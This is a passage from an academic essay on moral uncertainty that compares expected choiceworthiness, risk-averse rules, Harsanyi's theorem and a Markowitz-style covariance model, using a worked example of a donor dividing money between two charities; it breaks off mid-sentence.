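Suppose an agent has credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in T1, T2 and T3. The correlation between T1 and T2 is 0.9, and T3 is uncorrelated with both. The covariances are then

- T1: 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.57
- T2: 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.57
- T3: 0.4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.40

T3 is the most probable theory, but the combined score follows T1 and T2 more closely because they form a bloc.

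This seems to violate equal say, but it is hard to see how the agent could do better. If the correlation were 1, T1 and T2 would be the same theory for these options, with a combined credence of 0.6, and the covariances would be 0.6 and 0.4. Removing the bloc's advantage would bring back the problem with My Favourite Theory, under which a view loses influence when someone distinguishes two versions of it.

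Making the covariances match the credences, in the ratio 3 : 3 : 4, would require weights of about 0.22, 0.22 and 0.56 on T1, T2 and T3. If T1 and T2 both favoured one option by a certain margin, and T3 favoured another by the same margin, the agent would then have to follow T3, though she is 60% confident that it is wrong. With the original weights, she follows T3 only if its margin is more than one and a half times the margin shared by T1 and T2, which seems much more reasonable.

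Bloc influence does make mistakes about credence more serious. A philosopher who knows of twelve variants of utilitarianism and only one form of Kantianism may give each of the thirteen theories the same credence, and utilitarianism will then dominate her decisions for no good reason. But the mistake is in her credences, so she should correct those.

The donor's two theories have a correlation of −1, because every pound that improves her gift on one theory worsens it on the other. The covariances are 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for T1 and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for T2, for any value of k. Under variance normalisation, she therefore doesn't need to find an exchange rate, but she should still give everything to charity A, which is the worst possible division on T2.

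## Whether to be risk-averse across moral theories

Under MEC, the donor gives everything to charity A, although there is a 40% chance that this is the worst thing she could do with the money. That chance matters only through its effect on expected choiceworthiness, so MEC is *risk-neutral*. An agent is *risk-averse* about choiceworthiness if she would rather have an option's expected choiceworthiness for certain than the option itself. A risk-averse donor would prefer a gift worth 6 on both theories to one worth 10 on T1 and 0 on T2, and she might still prefer it if it were worth slightly less than 6 on both.

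Risk aversion is different from diminishing returns. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, point out that most people would take an astronomical fortune for certain over an even chance of twice as much or nothing. Doubling such a fortune adds little to anyone's life, so even a risk-neutral person could choose the certain fortune. The donor's last pound does as much good as her first, so she has a reason to split her gift only if she minds the risk itself.

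### Two risk-averse rules

One way to build in risk aversion is to apply a *concave* function f, whose graph gets flatter as it rises, to each theory's values before averaging them:

score(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ·f(CWᵢ(a)).

If f is the square root, a rise from 0 to 1 counts as much as a rise from 1 to 4. The donor's score for giving a share x to A is then 0.6√(10x) + 0.4√(10(1 − x)). Apart from a constant factor, this is the formula we had when each charity's returns grew as the square root of the money it received, so the best share is again 9/13, or about 69%.

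Lara Buchak's rule, from her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), keeps the values the same and changes the weight given to probabilities. We start with the option's worst possible value, since the agent is sure to get at least that much. We then add the gain from each possible value to the next-better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better value. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², gains that are less than certain count for less, and the agent is risk-averse.

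Giving everything to A then scores 0 + 0.6² × 10 = 3.6. If the donor gives A a share x of at least half, the worst value is 10(1 − x), on T2, and the score is

10(1 − x) + 0.36 × [10x − 10(1 − x)] = 6.4 − 2.8x.

Every pound she gives to A beyond half lowers this score. A similar calculation shows that giving A less than half is also worse, so she should divide the money equally.

| Share given to A | MEC | Square-root rule | Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² |
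|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.00 | 1.90 | 3.60 |
| 69% | 5.38 | 2.28 | 4.46 |
| 60% | 5.20 | 2.27 | 4.72 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 2.24 | 5.00 |
| 0% | 4.00 | 1.26 | 1.60 |

Under the square-root rule, the best division changes gradually with the donor's credence. Under Buchak's rule with this r, she should divide the money equally if her credence in T1 is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and otherwise give everything to one charity. Her choice still jumps, as it does under MEC, but at different credences.

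Both rules also require more information than MEC. In Lloyd's original numbers, the gift is worth 100 + 400x on T1 and 500 − 400x on T2. Subtracting 100 from all the values made no difference to MEC, but it changes the best share under the square-root rule from 79% to 69%. Adding the same constant to both theories' values doesn't affect Buchak's rule. But if we add 10 to T2's values alone, T2's value is never the lower one, and the donor should give everything to A. A risk-averse agent therefore needs level comparability as well as unit comparability, and it is even harder to say what makes comparisons of absolute levels true.

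### Whether choiceworthiness is like money or like utility

MacAskill and colleagues would adopt Buchak's rule across moral theories if and only if it is correct for uncertainty about ordinary facts, a question they leave open. They suggest that the risk-neutral form of MEC could be defended with axioms that Martin Peterson published in 2004. Whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms start from a ranking of gambles, Peterson's start from outcomes that already have utilities on an interval scale. In the moral case, the theories supply that scale, which answers critics' usual objection that it has to come from somewhere else.

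The choice of axioms matters because standard expected utility theory allows people to be risk-averse about money. Someone who turns down a fair bet can satisfy every axiom, since her utility may be a concave function of her wealth. If choiceworthiness is like money, the donor can likewise maximise the expected square root of choiceworthiness without being irrational by the usual standard, but if it is like utility, she should follow MEC. So treating moral uncertainty like empirical uncertainty doesn't settle whether she may hedge unless we also know whether choiceworthiness is more like money or utility.

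### Theories with their own attitudes to risk

Moral theories can also disagree about risk. One might imply that saving four people for certain is better than an even chance of saving ten, while another implies the opposite. Dietrich and Jabarian build a model that allows for such disagreement. They call a theory *vNM-type*, after von Neumann and Morgenstern, if the value it gives a gamble is always the expected value of the outcome. A risk-averse theory gives a gamble a lower value than that.

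In their example, an agent divides her credence equally between two risk-averse theories. Option 1 has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other, so the only risk is moral. Option 2 is equally likely to produce an outcome worth 4 on both theories or one worth 0 on both, so the only risk is empirical. Because the theories are risk-averse, each values option 2 at 1 instead of its expected value of 2.

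Dietrich and Jabarian describe four ways to work out an expected value when both kinds of risk are present.

- *Standard Expectationalism* takes the value each theory gives to the whole option and averages these values over the theories.
- *Ex-Post Expectationalism* takes the value of each possible outcome on each theory and averages over both.
- *Ex-Ante Expectationalism* first combines all the uncertainty into a single set of chances, such as a 50% chance of getting 4 and a 50% chance of getting 0. It then takes the value each theory gives to facing those chances, and averages.
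- *Reverse Expectationalism* does the same for each outcome separately, combining only the moral uncertainty, and then averages over the outcomes.

| Method | Option 1 (moral risk) | Option 2 (empirical risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-Post | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-Ante | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | 1 | 2 |

Dietrich and Jabarian say that philosophers have taken the standard method for granted. But here it penalises empirical risk and not moral risk, which is awkward for anyone who defends MEC by arguing that the two should be treated alike. The formula we used to add empirical uncertainty to MEC takes an ordinary expected value within each theory. It therefore follows the Ex-Post method and treats both risks alike, but only by overriding what the theories imply about gambles.

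The four methods always agree if and only if the agent is certain that value is vNM-type. Dietrich and Jabarian think few people, if any, are certain of this.

Dietrich and Jabarian call a rule *risk-impartial* if it takes its attitude to risk from the theories the agent finds credible. Ex-Ante Expectationalism is risk-impartial about both kinds of risk. In an earlier version of the paper, *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (2018), they conditionally defended this method because it respects the agent's beliefs about risk instead of imposing an arbitrary attitude. The later paper leaves the defence for other work.

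Suppose the donor is certain that morality requires risk aversion, and that each of her theories values a gamble by averaging the square roots of the possible values and squaring the result. On the Ex-Ante method, giving everything to A is worth (0.6√10)² = 3.6, while giving 69% to A is worth 5.2, the most she can achieve. If both theories are risk-neutral, she should give everything to A. So on this method, whether she should hedge depends on her moral beliefs about risk.

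That is attractive, but it goes beyond what a theory implies. A theory on which doctors should not gamble with patients' lives is about what might happen to the patients. It may have no implications about how to act on the chance that the theory itself is false. To extend it to that chance, we have to assume that a risk is equally bad whether its source is medical or moral, which a defender of MEC can deny.

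### Nissan-Rozen's dilemma

*Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen 2015) presents a counter-example to MEC and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. The difficulty is that an agent's attitude to risk may differ from the one prescribed by a theory she thinks may be true, and she then has to use one or the other.

A simple case shows what is wrong with each choice. An agent with equal credence in T1 and T2 has one grant to award and can't divide it. Charity A is worth 10 on T1 and 0 on T2, charity B is worth 0 on T1 and 10 on T2, and charity C is worth 4 on both. She can also toss a fair coin between A and B. Suppose that she is risk-neutral but both theories are risk-averse in the way just described, so each values an even chance of 10 or 0 at 2.5.

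If she uses her own attitude, she values the coin toss at 5 and C at 4, so she tosses the coin. But on both theories C is better than tossing the coin, so she is certain that she is doing the worse thing. She would toss the coin even if she were certain of T1.

One reply is that attitudes to risk are a matter of rationality or personal taste, so moral theories have no authority over them. This may be right for someone gambling with her own money, but it is much less plausible when other people's lives are at stake, and many moral views restrict such gambles. Dietrich and Jabarian also argue that a theory of moral uncertainty should take people's moral beliefs as given, even those that may be mistaken. If an agent believes that morality requires risk aversion, her decision rule should account for that belief.

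Suppose instead that she uses each theory's own attitude to risk and then averages, as the standard method requires. The coin toss is now worth 2.5, so she chooses C. But A and B are each worth 5 on average, so if the coin had already landed, she would prefer whichever charity it had selected over C. She therefore rejects the coin toss for an option she considers worse than either possible result.

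Nissan-Rozen suggests that rules like MEC fail because they falsely assume that intertheoretic comparisons are meaningful. In the grant case, giving up these comparisons would remove the conflict. C is better than the coin toss on each theory, but we can say that A is better than C only by comparing a gain of 6 on T1 with a loss of 4 on T2. This solution is drastic, however, since some theories seem to have enough in common to be comparable.

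The Ex-Ante method is a less drastic solution. A, B and the coin toss all give the agent an even chance of 10 or 0, so all three are worth 2.5, and she should choose C both before and after the toss. This works because both theories have the same attitude to risk. It can fail when the agent doesn't know how risk-averse to be.

Suppose she is sure that only the number of lives saved matters, but divides her credence equally between risk neutrality and the same form of risk aversion. One project saves 6 people for certain. Another has an even chance of saving 16 people or nobody, which is worth 8 on the risk-neutral view and 4 on the risk-averse view. Each project is worth 6 on average across the two views. Tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 7 on the risk-neutral view and about 4.95 on the risk-averse view, for an average of about 5.97. If a third project were worth 5.98 on both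 views, she would choose it over the coin toss, even though she would prefer either of the projects the toss could select.

MacAskill and colleagues reply to Nissan-Rozen that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously and is unsure how risk-averse morality requires her to be should not accept the principle he calls "Standard Dominance". Without that principle, they say, his argument has no force. In cases like this one, a similar reply would mean giving up the idea that if an option is worse than every possible result of a gamble, the gamble must be at least as good as that option. This idea seems hard to reject when we consider the results one at a time, but an agent who may be obliged to follow a risk-averse theory can't consider them that way, because such a theory is partly about how the possible results relate to one another.

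### Harsanyi's theorem for moral theories

Both of these problems disappear if the theories and the agent are all risk-neutral about choiceworthiness. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that helps explain why. It concerns how a society's preferences relate to those of its members. *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper 2023) applies it to a single agent and the theories in which she has some credence.

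The theorem assumes that each theory's ranking of gambles satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the agent's own ranking does too. It also assumes that if one gamble is at least as good as another on every theory, the agent ranks it at least as high. This last assumption is a form of *ex ante Pareto*, which compares prospects by their expected values on each theory, before anyone knows the outcome.

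Let uᵢ be a utility function that represents theory Tᵢ's ranking of gambles. The theorem then implies that the agent's ranking is represented by

U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ,

where none of the weights c₁, …, cₙ is negative.

The reasoning is roughly as follows. Suppose that, on each theory, two gambles have equal expected utility. Each is then at least as good as the other on every theory, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Her evaluation of a gamble can therefore depend only on its list of expected utilities, one for each theory. By the axioms, she values a coin toss between two gambles at the average of the values she gives them, and each theory's expected utilities average in the same way. Her evaluation must therefore be a weighted sum of the theories' expected utilities, plus a constant, and the Pareto condition allows us to choose weights that aren't negative.

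Hänni and Popper conclude that any rational way of deciding under moral uncertainty must give the same verdicts as maximising some such sum. MEC uses credences as the weights, while My Favourite Theory gives the most probable theory a weight of 1 and the others 0. If we are free to rescale the theories, we can turn any positive weights into credences by multiplying each uᵢ by cᵢ/pᵢ. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the donor's k. It does require her to use the same weights in every choice she makes with the same credences, which the narrow normalisation rules don't do.

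### The price of hedging

Suppose now that both theories in the grant example are risk-neutral but the agent dislikes risk. The coin toss has an expected value of 5 on each theory, and C is worth 4 on each. If the weights aren't both 0, the coin toss's score of 5(c₁ + c₂) is higher than C's score of 4(c₁ + c₂). At least one of A and B scores at least as much as the coin toss. An agent who satisfies Harsanyi's premises and cares about either theory will therefore never choose C.

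A risk-averse agent might well choose C, since it is the only option certain to do some good. She can apply the square root in two ways. She can take the square root of each possible final value and then average the results, or she can work out the option's expected value under each theory, take the square root of each, and then average those.

| Option | Expected value on T1 and T2 | MEC | Roots of final values | Roots of expected values |
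|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| B | 0, 10 | 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| C | 4, 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5, 5 | 5 | 1.58 | 2.24 |

If she is averse to spread in the final values, she chooses C over the coin toss. This violates ex ante Pareto, because the coin toss has a higher expected value on both theories. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² leads to the same choice, since it gives the coin toss a score of 0.5² × 10 = 2.5.

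If she is averse only to spread in the theories' expected values, she accepts the coin toss, because it has the same expected value under both theories. But she then prefers the toss to getting either prize for certain. This violates *independence*, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which requires that replacing one possible prize in a gamble with an equally good one makes the gamble neither better nor worse. She considers A and B equally good, so a coin toss between them should be no better than B for certain.

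The donor faces the same dilemma when she wants to divide her money. Suppose her theories are risk-neutral and value is proportional to money. Then giving a share x to A and the rest to B has the same value on each theory as a gamble that gives everything to A with probability x and everything to B otherwise. By ex ante Pareto, she must be indifferent between the division and the gamble. By independence, the gamble can't be better than both of its possible outcomes. So she can't strictly prefer the division to both of those outcomes without rejecting one of these principles. If Susan weighed her theories equally, she could split the drug without rejecting either principle, because her split was much better on each theory than a coin toss between the two patients would have been.

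### Which premise to reject

An agent can defend refusing the coin toss by pointing out that whether it selects A or B, she will wish she had C instead. It seems odd to choose a gamble that she knows she will regret. The theories agree that the gamble is good only because each assigns a high value to a different result, so perhaps she shouldn't give their agreement much weight. Still, one of the theories is true, and she knows that the coin toss has the higher expected value on that theory, so a conscientious person needs a strong reason to turn it down.

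Independence may look like the easier principle to give up, since Buchak and others already reject it for ordinary gambles. Peter Diamond's 1967 argument against it doesn't carry over to moral theories. Diamond argued that society might reasonably prefer tossing a coin for an indivisible good to giving it to one of two people, because the toss gives both a fair chance. Moral theories can't be treated unfairly, as Sepielli noted in discussing Lockhart's principle. The coin toss doesn't make the agent any safer either, since it gives her a 50% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 50% chance of doing none, the same as choosing A.

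Rejecting independence also makes her choices unstable. She prefers the coin toss to C, but once the coin has landed she prefers C to the result. If each swap carried a small fee, she might pay to trade C for the coin toss and then pay again to get C back, leaving her worse off according to both theories. She could avoid this by looking ahead, or by resolving to accept the result, but then she would have to keep a prize she considers worse than C.

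One can also hedge while accepting both principles. Harsanyi took von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities to measure how good things are for people. Dietrich and Jabarian side with the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, who object that these utilities are only one of many ways to represent a person's ranking. Likewise, a moral theory's utility function can be a concave function of choiceworthiness, and a weighted sum of such utilities is risk-averse about choiceworthiness.

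Suppose, for instance, that each theory ranks gambles by the average square root of choiceworthiness. Each then gives the coin toss a utility of 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, and C a utility of 2. If the agent weights the theories equally, she scores A, B and the coin toss at about 1.58 each and C at 2. She therefore chooses C, consistent with the theories' shared ranking of C above the coin toss. She also satisfies independence, because she maximises the expected value of a single utility function.

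This is the best defence of hedging, but it works only if the theories themselves are risk-averse. The agent can't choose a concave function just because she likes the result. If the donor's two theories are risk-neutral about choiceworthiness, she has to reject ex ante Pareto or independence to justify dividing her money. She has more reason to reject ex ante Pareto, because she is worried about the chance of doing no good, and tossing coins wouldn't reduce that chance.

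## How a covariance model of hedging works

If the donor gives up ex ante Pareto or independence so that she can divide her money, she still has to decide how much to give to each charity. Investors face a similar question about shares, and since the 1950s they have had a precise way to answer it.

### Markowitz's rule for investors

*Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) begins by rejecting the rule that an investor should maximise her expected return. A portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns on its shares, so no mixture can do better than the best single share, and an investor following the rule never has a reason to prefer a diversified portfolio to every undiversified one. Markowitz thought diversification was "both observed and sensible", so he concluded that the rule must be wrong. MEC sends the donor's whole gift to charity A for the same mathematical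 reason, though a defender of MEC can reply that diversification may be sensible for money but not for choiceworthiness.

Markowitz's alternative treats expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. Suppose wet and dry summers are equally likely. A share in an umbrella company returns £10 in a wet summer and £2 in a dry one, and a share in a sun-cream company does the reverse. Each share has an expected return of £6. Its actual return is always £4 above or below that, so its variance, the average squared distance from the expected return, is 4² = 16.

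The *covariance* of two shares measures how much they move together. For each state of the world, we multiply one share's deviation from its expected return by the other's, and then average the products. In a wet summer the umbrella share returns 4 more than expected and the sun-cream share returns 4 less, so the product is −16. The product is also −16 in a dry summer, so the covariance is −16. Dividing this by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which is −1.

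If an investor puts a share w of her money into A and the rest into B, the variance of her portfolio is

w²·Var(A) + (1 − w)²·Var(B) + 2w(1 − w)·Cov(A, B).

If she puts half her money in umbrellas and half in sun cream, the variance is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. She gets £6 whatever the weather, and has given up none of her expected return.

Because of the last term, the number of holdings matters less than people might think. In Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size that also includes mining, manufacturing and public utilities. Railways tend to do badly at the same time, so their covariances are high.

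Usually an investor can reduce her variance only by accepting a lower expected return. Markowitz calls a portfolio *efficient* if no other offers at least as much expected return with less variance, or more expected return with no more variance. He leaves the investor to choose among the efficient portfolios. One simple way to choose is to maximise

expected return − (k/2) × variance,

where k measures how much she dislikes risk. Markowitz's paper does not contain this formula, but it is a special case of the preferences he discusses, which rise with expected return and fall with variance. His idea is still central to the field, although Palomar (2024), in *Portfolio Optimization*, reports that most practitioners combine the plain version with rules of thumb or avoid it altogether.

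### Theories in place of the weather

To build the moral version, we treat options as assets and moral theories as the states in which they pay. The agent's credences take the place of the probabilities of a wet or dry summer. The covariance of options A and B is then

Cov(A, B) = Σᵢ pᵢ·[CWᵢ(A) − EC(A)]·[CWᵢ(B) − EC(B)],

and the variance of an option is its covariance with itself. The score of any option or mixture of options is

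EC − (k/2) × variance.

This variance is a spread across theories, not across options as in variance normalisation.

For the donor, A is worth 10 on T1 and 0 on T2, with an EC of 6. B is worth 0 and 10, with an EC of 4. So

- Var(A) = 0.6 × 4² + 0.4 × (−6)² = 24
- Var(B) = 0.6 × (−4)² + 0.4 × 6² = 24
- Cov(A, B) = 0.6 × 4 × (−4) + 0.4 × (−6) × 6 = −24.

The correlation is −1, as with the umbrellas and the sun cream. But when an agent has only two theories, any two options whose values differ between the theories must have a correlation of 1 or −1, because each option is better on one theory than on the other. Covariance adds information only when there are at least three theories.

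Suppose an agent is unsure whether animals matter morally and whether future people do. She gives each claim a credence of 0.5 and treats them as independent, so she has four theories with a credence of 0.25 each. A charity that improves conditions on farms is worth 10 to her if animals matter and 0 if they don't, so its expected choiceworthiness (EC) is 5 and its variance is 25. She is thinking of giving half her money to a second charity with the same EC and variance.

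| Second charity | When it is worth 10 | Covariance with the first | Variance of an equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another farm charity | Animals matter | 25 | 25 |
| A fund for future people | Future people matter | 0 | 12.5 |
| Medical research that harms animals | Animals don't matter | −25 | 0 |

EC alone gives her no reason to prefer any of these options. The covariance model ranks the medical research highest because it is valuable under exactly those theories where the farm charity isn't, so her total is the same under every theory. Some people will find that perverse, since half her money would then pay for the kind of harm that the other half is meant to prevent. But the model measures only how much her total varies between theories.

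A donor who spreads her money over sixty farm charities is like the investor with sixty railways. She has protected herself against the failure of any one charity, but if animals don't matter then all sixty gifts are wasted, and her variance across theories is still 25. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, calls the general point the "law of the average covariance". If she divides her money equally among n charities, each with a variance of 25, and every pair has a covariance of c, then the variance of the whole is

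25/n + (1 − 1/n)·c.

With c = 10, sixty charities bring the variance down to about 10.25, and no number of charities can bring it below 10. This limit may well be tighter in ethics than in finance, because many good causes depend on the same few disputed claims, such as whether distant strangers matter as much as neighbours. Adding more such causes doesn't hedge against those claims being false.

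The moral model is easier to use than the original in one respect, because the donor can calculate her covariances exactly once she has her credences and the choiceworthiness of each option. An investor has to estimate covariances, and Markowitz suggests starting from past returns and adjusting the figures by judgement. But the donor's inputs are much less reliable than a table of share prices, and no record of past results can correct them. Like the other risk-averse rules, the model also requires level comparability.

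### The donor's best division

If the donor gives a share w to A, her gift has an EC of 4 + 2w. Putting her variances and covariance into the formula for a portfolio gives

24w² + 24(1 − w)² − 48w(1 − w) = 24(2w − 1)².

This is 0 when she divides the money equally and 24 when she gives everything to either charity. Her score is therefore

4 + 2w − 12k(2w − 1)².

Moving money towards A raises the first part at a constant rate of 2. It raises the penalty at a rate of 48k(2w − 1), which starts at 0 when w is one-half and grows steadily. At the best division the two rates are equal, so

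w = 1/2 + 1/(48k).

If k is below 1/24, or about 0.042, the formula gives a share greater than 1. The donor would want to take money from B to give more to A, much as an investor might sell shares she doesn't own. Markowitz rules out such sales, and the donor can't make them, so she gives everything to A. If k is 0.1, she gives A about 71%. As k grows, the share approaches one-half but never reaches it, because a small step away from an equal division adds almost no variance.

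The table shows the scores for three values of k.

| Share given to A | EC | Variance | Score, k = 0.02 | Score, k = 0.1 | Score, k = 0.208 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.00 | 24.00 | 5.76 | 4.80 | 3.50 |
| 71% | 5.42 | 4.23 | 5.38 | 5.21 | 4.98 |
| 60% | 5.20 | 0.96 | 5.19 | 5.15 | 5.10 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0% | 4.00 | 24.00 | 3.76 | 2.80 | 1.50 |

A donor who prefers higher EC and lower variance should not give most of her money to the charity favoured by her less probable theory, even if she has no idea what k should be. Giving 30% to A has the same variance as giving 70%, but an EC of 4.6 instead of 5.4. Whenever A gets less than half, swapping the two charities' shares raises EC without changing the variance, so only divisions that give A at least half are efficient.

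To choose within that range she needs a value for k, and one way to get it is from the square-root rule. For any smooth concave function f, averaging f over the theories ranks options in approximately the same way as EC − (k/2) × variance, provided that the values don't stray too far from their mean and that we set

k = −f″/f′,

where f′ is the slope of f at the mean and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. (The factor of one-half in the score comes from this approximation.) For the square root, k is 1 divided by twice the mean. The donor's mean is about 5, so k is about 0.1. The covariance model then has her give 71% to A, and the square-root rule itself has her give 69%. Markowitz defended the use of mean and variance in 1976 on similar grounds, as a cheap substitute for expected utility when the two agree closely.

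This helps explain k, but it doesn't show that 0.1 is the right value. A donor who preferred a different concave function would get a different k. The value of k also depends on the units. If we multiply all the values on both theories by 10, the EC grows tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so we have to divide k by 10 to leave her choice unchanged.

At k = 0.208, the donor gives A 60% of her money, which is also her credence in T1. Lloyd complains that no theory of moral uncertainty proposed before his own supports a division in proportion to credence in cases like this. The covariance model doesn't really support one either. If her credence in T1 is p, the best share is

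w = 1/2 + (2p − 1)/[40k·p(1 − p)],

again with a maximum of 1. Keep k at 0.208 and raise her credence to 0.8, and she should give A 95%, not 80%. To get a proportional division at that credence, she would have to raise k to about 0.31. We would have to choose a new attitude to risk each time her credence changed, which is just a way of writing the answer into the formula. So a donor who is sure that 60% is the right share has found a reason to doubt the model, or at least a reason to look elsewhere for an explanation.

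### Uncertainty about the facts

So far the donor has known exactly what her gift would achieve. *Descriptive Uncertainty and Maximizing Expected Choice-Worthiness* (Kernohan, 2021) drops that assumption by treating choiceworthiness as a random variable. An option has a range of possible values on each theory, depending on the non-moral facts, and the range is wider when the agent knows less about them.

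MEC takes account only of the average. Kernohan objects that this ignores the chance that an option will fall below some threshold of impermissibility. Suppose that on a certain theory anything worth less than 0 is impermissible. One policy is worth 3 for certain, and another has an even chance of being worth 10 or −2. The second has an average of 4, so MEC favours it, although it is as likely as not to turn out impermissible. (Kernohan's abstract gives the higher average to the option with less spread, but MEC would then choose that option anyway, so the awkward case is the reverse.)

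A defender of MEC can reasonably answer that if crossing the threshold is especially bad, a theory's numbers should already reflect that, and −2 is too mild. Besides, if permissibility depends on which other options are available, as MacAskill and colleagues hold, no fixed level of choiceworthiness separates the permissible from the impermissible. Kernohan's objection is strongest against someone who thinks that there is such a level and that the probability of falling below it matters in its own right.

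Kernohan's other objection to MEC is that it ignores covariance. Similar moral theories will usually respond to the facts in similar ways, so their values will be correlated. Two versions of utilitarianism, for example, will both rate a vaccination programme highly if the vaccine works and poorly if it doesn't. MEC is insensitive to this correlation because it changes the spread of the credence-weighted sum of the theories' values but not the mean.

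To see the size of the effect, take two theories with a credence of 0.5 each. Suppose that on both theories an option has the same mean and a standard deviation of 10, and write r for the correlation between the two theories' values. The variance of the weighted sum is

0.5² × 100 + 0.5² × 100 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100r = 50 + 50r.

The variance is 100 if the theories always agree, 50 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if they are exact opposites. If this variance is the risk that matters, an agent should worry less about an uncertain option when her theories disagree about which results would be good.

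### The weighted sum and the mixture

This may not be the risk that matters. In the abstract, Kernohan discusses only the weighted sum, but an agent who thinks exactly one of her theories is true also has to consider how choiceworthy her act will really be. The following derivation uses only the definitions of mean and variance.

Let X₁ and X₂ be the option's values on the two theories, both with mean m, and let M be its actual choiceworthiness. M equals X₁ if T1 is true and X₂ if T2 is true. Assume that which theory is true is independent of the empirical facts. Then

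Var(M) = 0.5 × E[(X₁ − m)²] + 0.5 × E[(X₂ − m)²] = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100.

The correlation r doesn't appear. Only one of the two values will be the true one, so how they move together doesn't affect how far the true value may be from its mean. Statisticians call M a *mixture* rather than a sum.

The two quantities can be far apart. For example, a government may be considering a trade reform that is equally likely to make the country richer and more unequal, or poorer and more equal. Only wealth has value under T1, and only equality has value under T2.

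| Result of the reform | Value on T1 | Value on T2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer and more unequal | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Poorer and more equal | −10 | 10 | 0 |

Here r is −1. The weighted sum is 0 either way, so by that measure the reform carries no risk and is equivalent to doing nothing. But if one of the theories is true, the reform is certain to be either an improvement or a mistake, so a risk-averse minister has a reason to prefer doing nothing.

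The mixture is also the quantity we need for the donor. In general, if an option has mean mᵢ and variance Vᵢ on theory Tᵢ, and m is the average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

Σᵢ pᵢVᵢ + Σᵢ pᵢ(mᵢ − m)².

The first term is the average empirical risk within the theories. The second is the moral risk, which is the variance used so far in the donor example. The variance of the weighted sum does not include moral risk. When the donor knows exactly what her gift will achieve, the weighted sum for giving everything to A is 6, with no variance. An agent who penalises variance in the weighted sum therefore has no reason to hedge between theories unless she is also uncertain about the facts.

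Suppose that charity A's project is equally likely to do twice as much good as expected or none. Giving everything to A is then worth 20 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. The variance of the mixture is 84, of which 60 comes from uncertainty about the project and 24 from uncertainty about which theory is right. The weighted sum is equally likely to be 12 or 0, so its variance is 36. With k = 0.1, the best share for A is as follows.

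| Variance the donor penalises | A's project is certain | A's project is a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 71% | 44% |
| Weighted sum | 100% | 56% |

The two versions recommend different divisions in both cases. When A's project is certain, only the mixture gives her any reason to divide the money.

*Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian 2019) defines a world as an empirical outcome paired with a standard of evaluation. A world's probability is the probability of the outcome multiplied by the credence in the standard. The trade reform has four worlds, two worth 10 and two worth −10, each with a probability of one-quarter. The covariance model measures the spread of value across all four.

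Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that moral and empirical beliefs are independent. In Podgorski's story of the angel's box, they aren't. Heloise knows that opening the box is worth 1 whichever theory is true, so the variance of the mixture should be 0. If we treat what is in the box as independent of the moral truth, we get two worlds worth 1 and two worth −2, and a variance of 2.25 that corresponds to no real risk. The remedy is the same as for MEC, but we apply it to each theory's variance as well as its mean.

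The weighted sum is the right quantity when the weights represent how much each good matters, not the probability that a theory is true. Someone might be certain that wealth and equality matter equally. For her, the weighted sum is the value of the reform, and the correlation is important because a gain in one good makes up for a loss in the other. But she holds a pluralist theory of value and is not morally uncertain.

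In a second case, the weights describe a population. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which discusses how to set credences for artificial agents, treats low credence in a theory and low support for it in a society as more or less the same thing. If half the citizens care about wealth and half about equality, the trade reform will please one half and disappoint the other whatever happens. A planner who wants to keep total satisfaction steady can then use the weighted sum, though she may reasonably worry about which half loses.

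Surveys can also be evidence about which theory is true, in which case the mixture is the better measure. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies these ideas to machine learning, suggests taking credences either from the system designer's beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders. The source of the weights makes no difference when calculating an average, but it can matter a great deal when calculating a variance, because a 0.5 degree of belief and a 0.5 share of the population call for different formulas.

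Another argument for the weighted sum applies even to an agent with real moral doubts. She will probably find out whether the reform made the country richer, but she may never find out whether wealth is what matters. The variance of the weighted sum measures how much her assessment of the reform would change if she learned the facts but remained unsure about the morality. If she wants to avoid unpleasant surprises, she should reduce this variance. But a conscientious person presumably minds doing wrong even if she never learns that she did, so the mixture is the natural choice for her.

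## Where the covariance model breaks and what can be repaired

The covariance model scores a mix of options by its expected choiceworthiness (EC) minus k/2 times its variance across theories. With k at 0.1, the highest-scoring mix gives 71% of the donor's money to charity A and the rest to charity B, which many people would find sensible. But this result depends on features of the numbers that moral theories may not supply, and in some choices the model gives plainly wrong answers. The calculations below are derived from the model's formula, except where a source is named. Economists and philosophers have made several of the same points, but about money or other rules for moral uncertainty.

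### Changing one theory's units

Suppose we multiply all of T2's values by 10 and leave T1's unchanged. Giving a share w to A is now worth 10w on T1 and 100(1 − w) on T2. These are equal when w = 100/110, so the zero-variance split now gives A 91% of the money instead of 50%.

MEC is sensitive to the same change, but it moves the donor's money the other way, from all to A to all to B. Under the covariance model her score is

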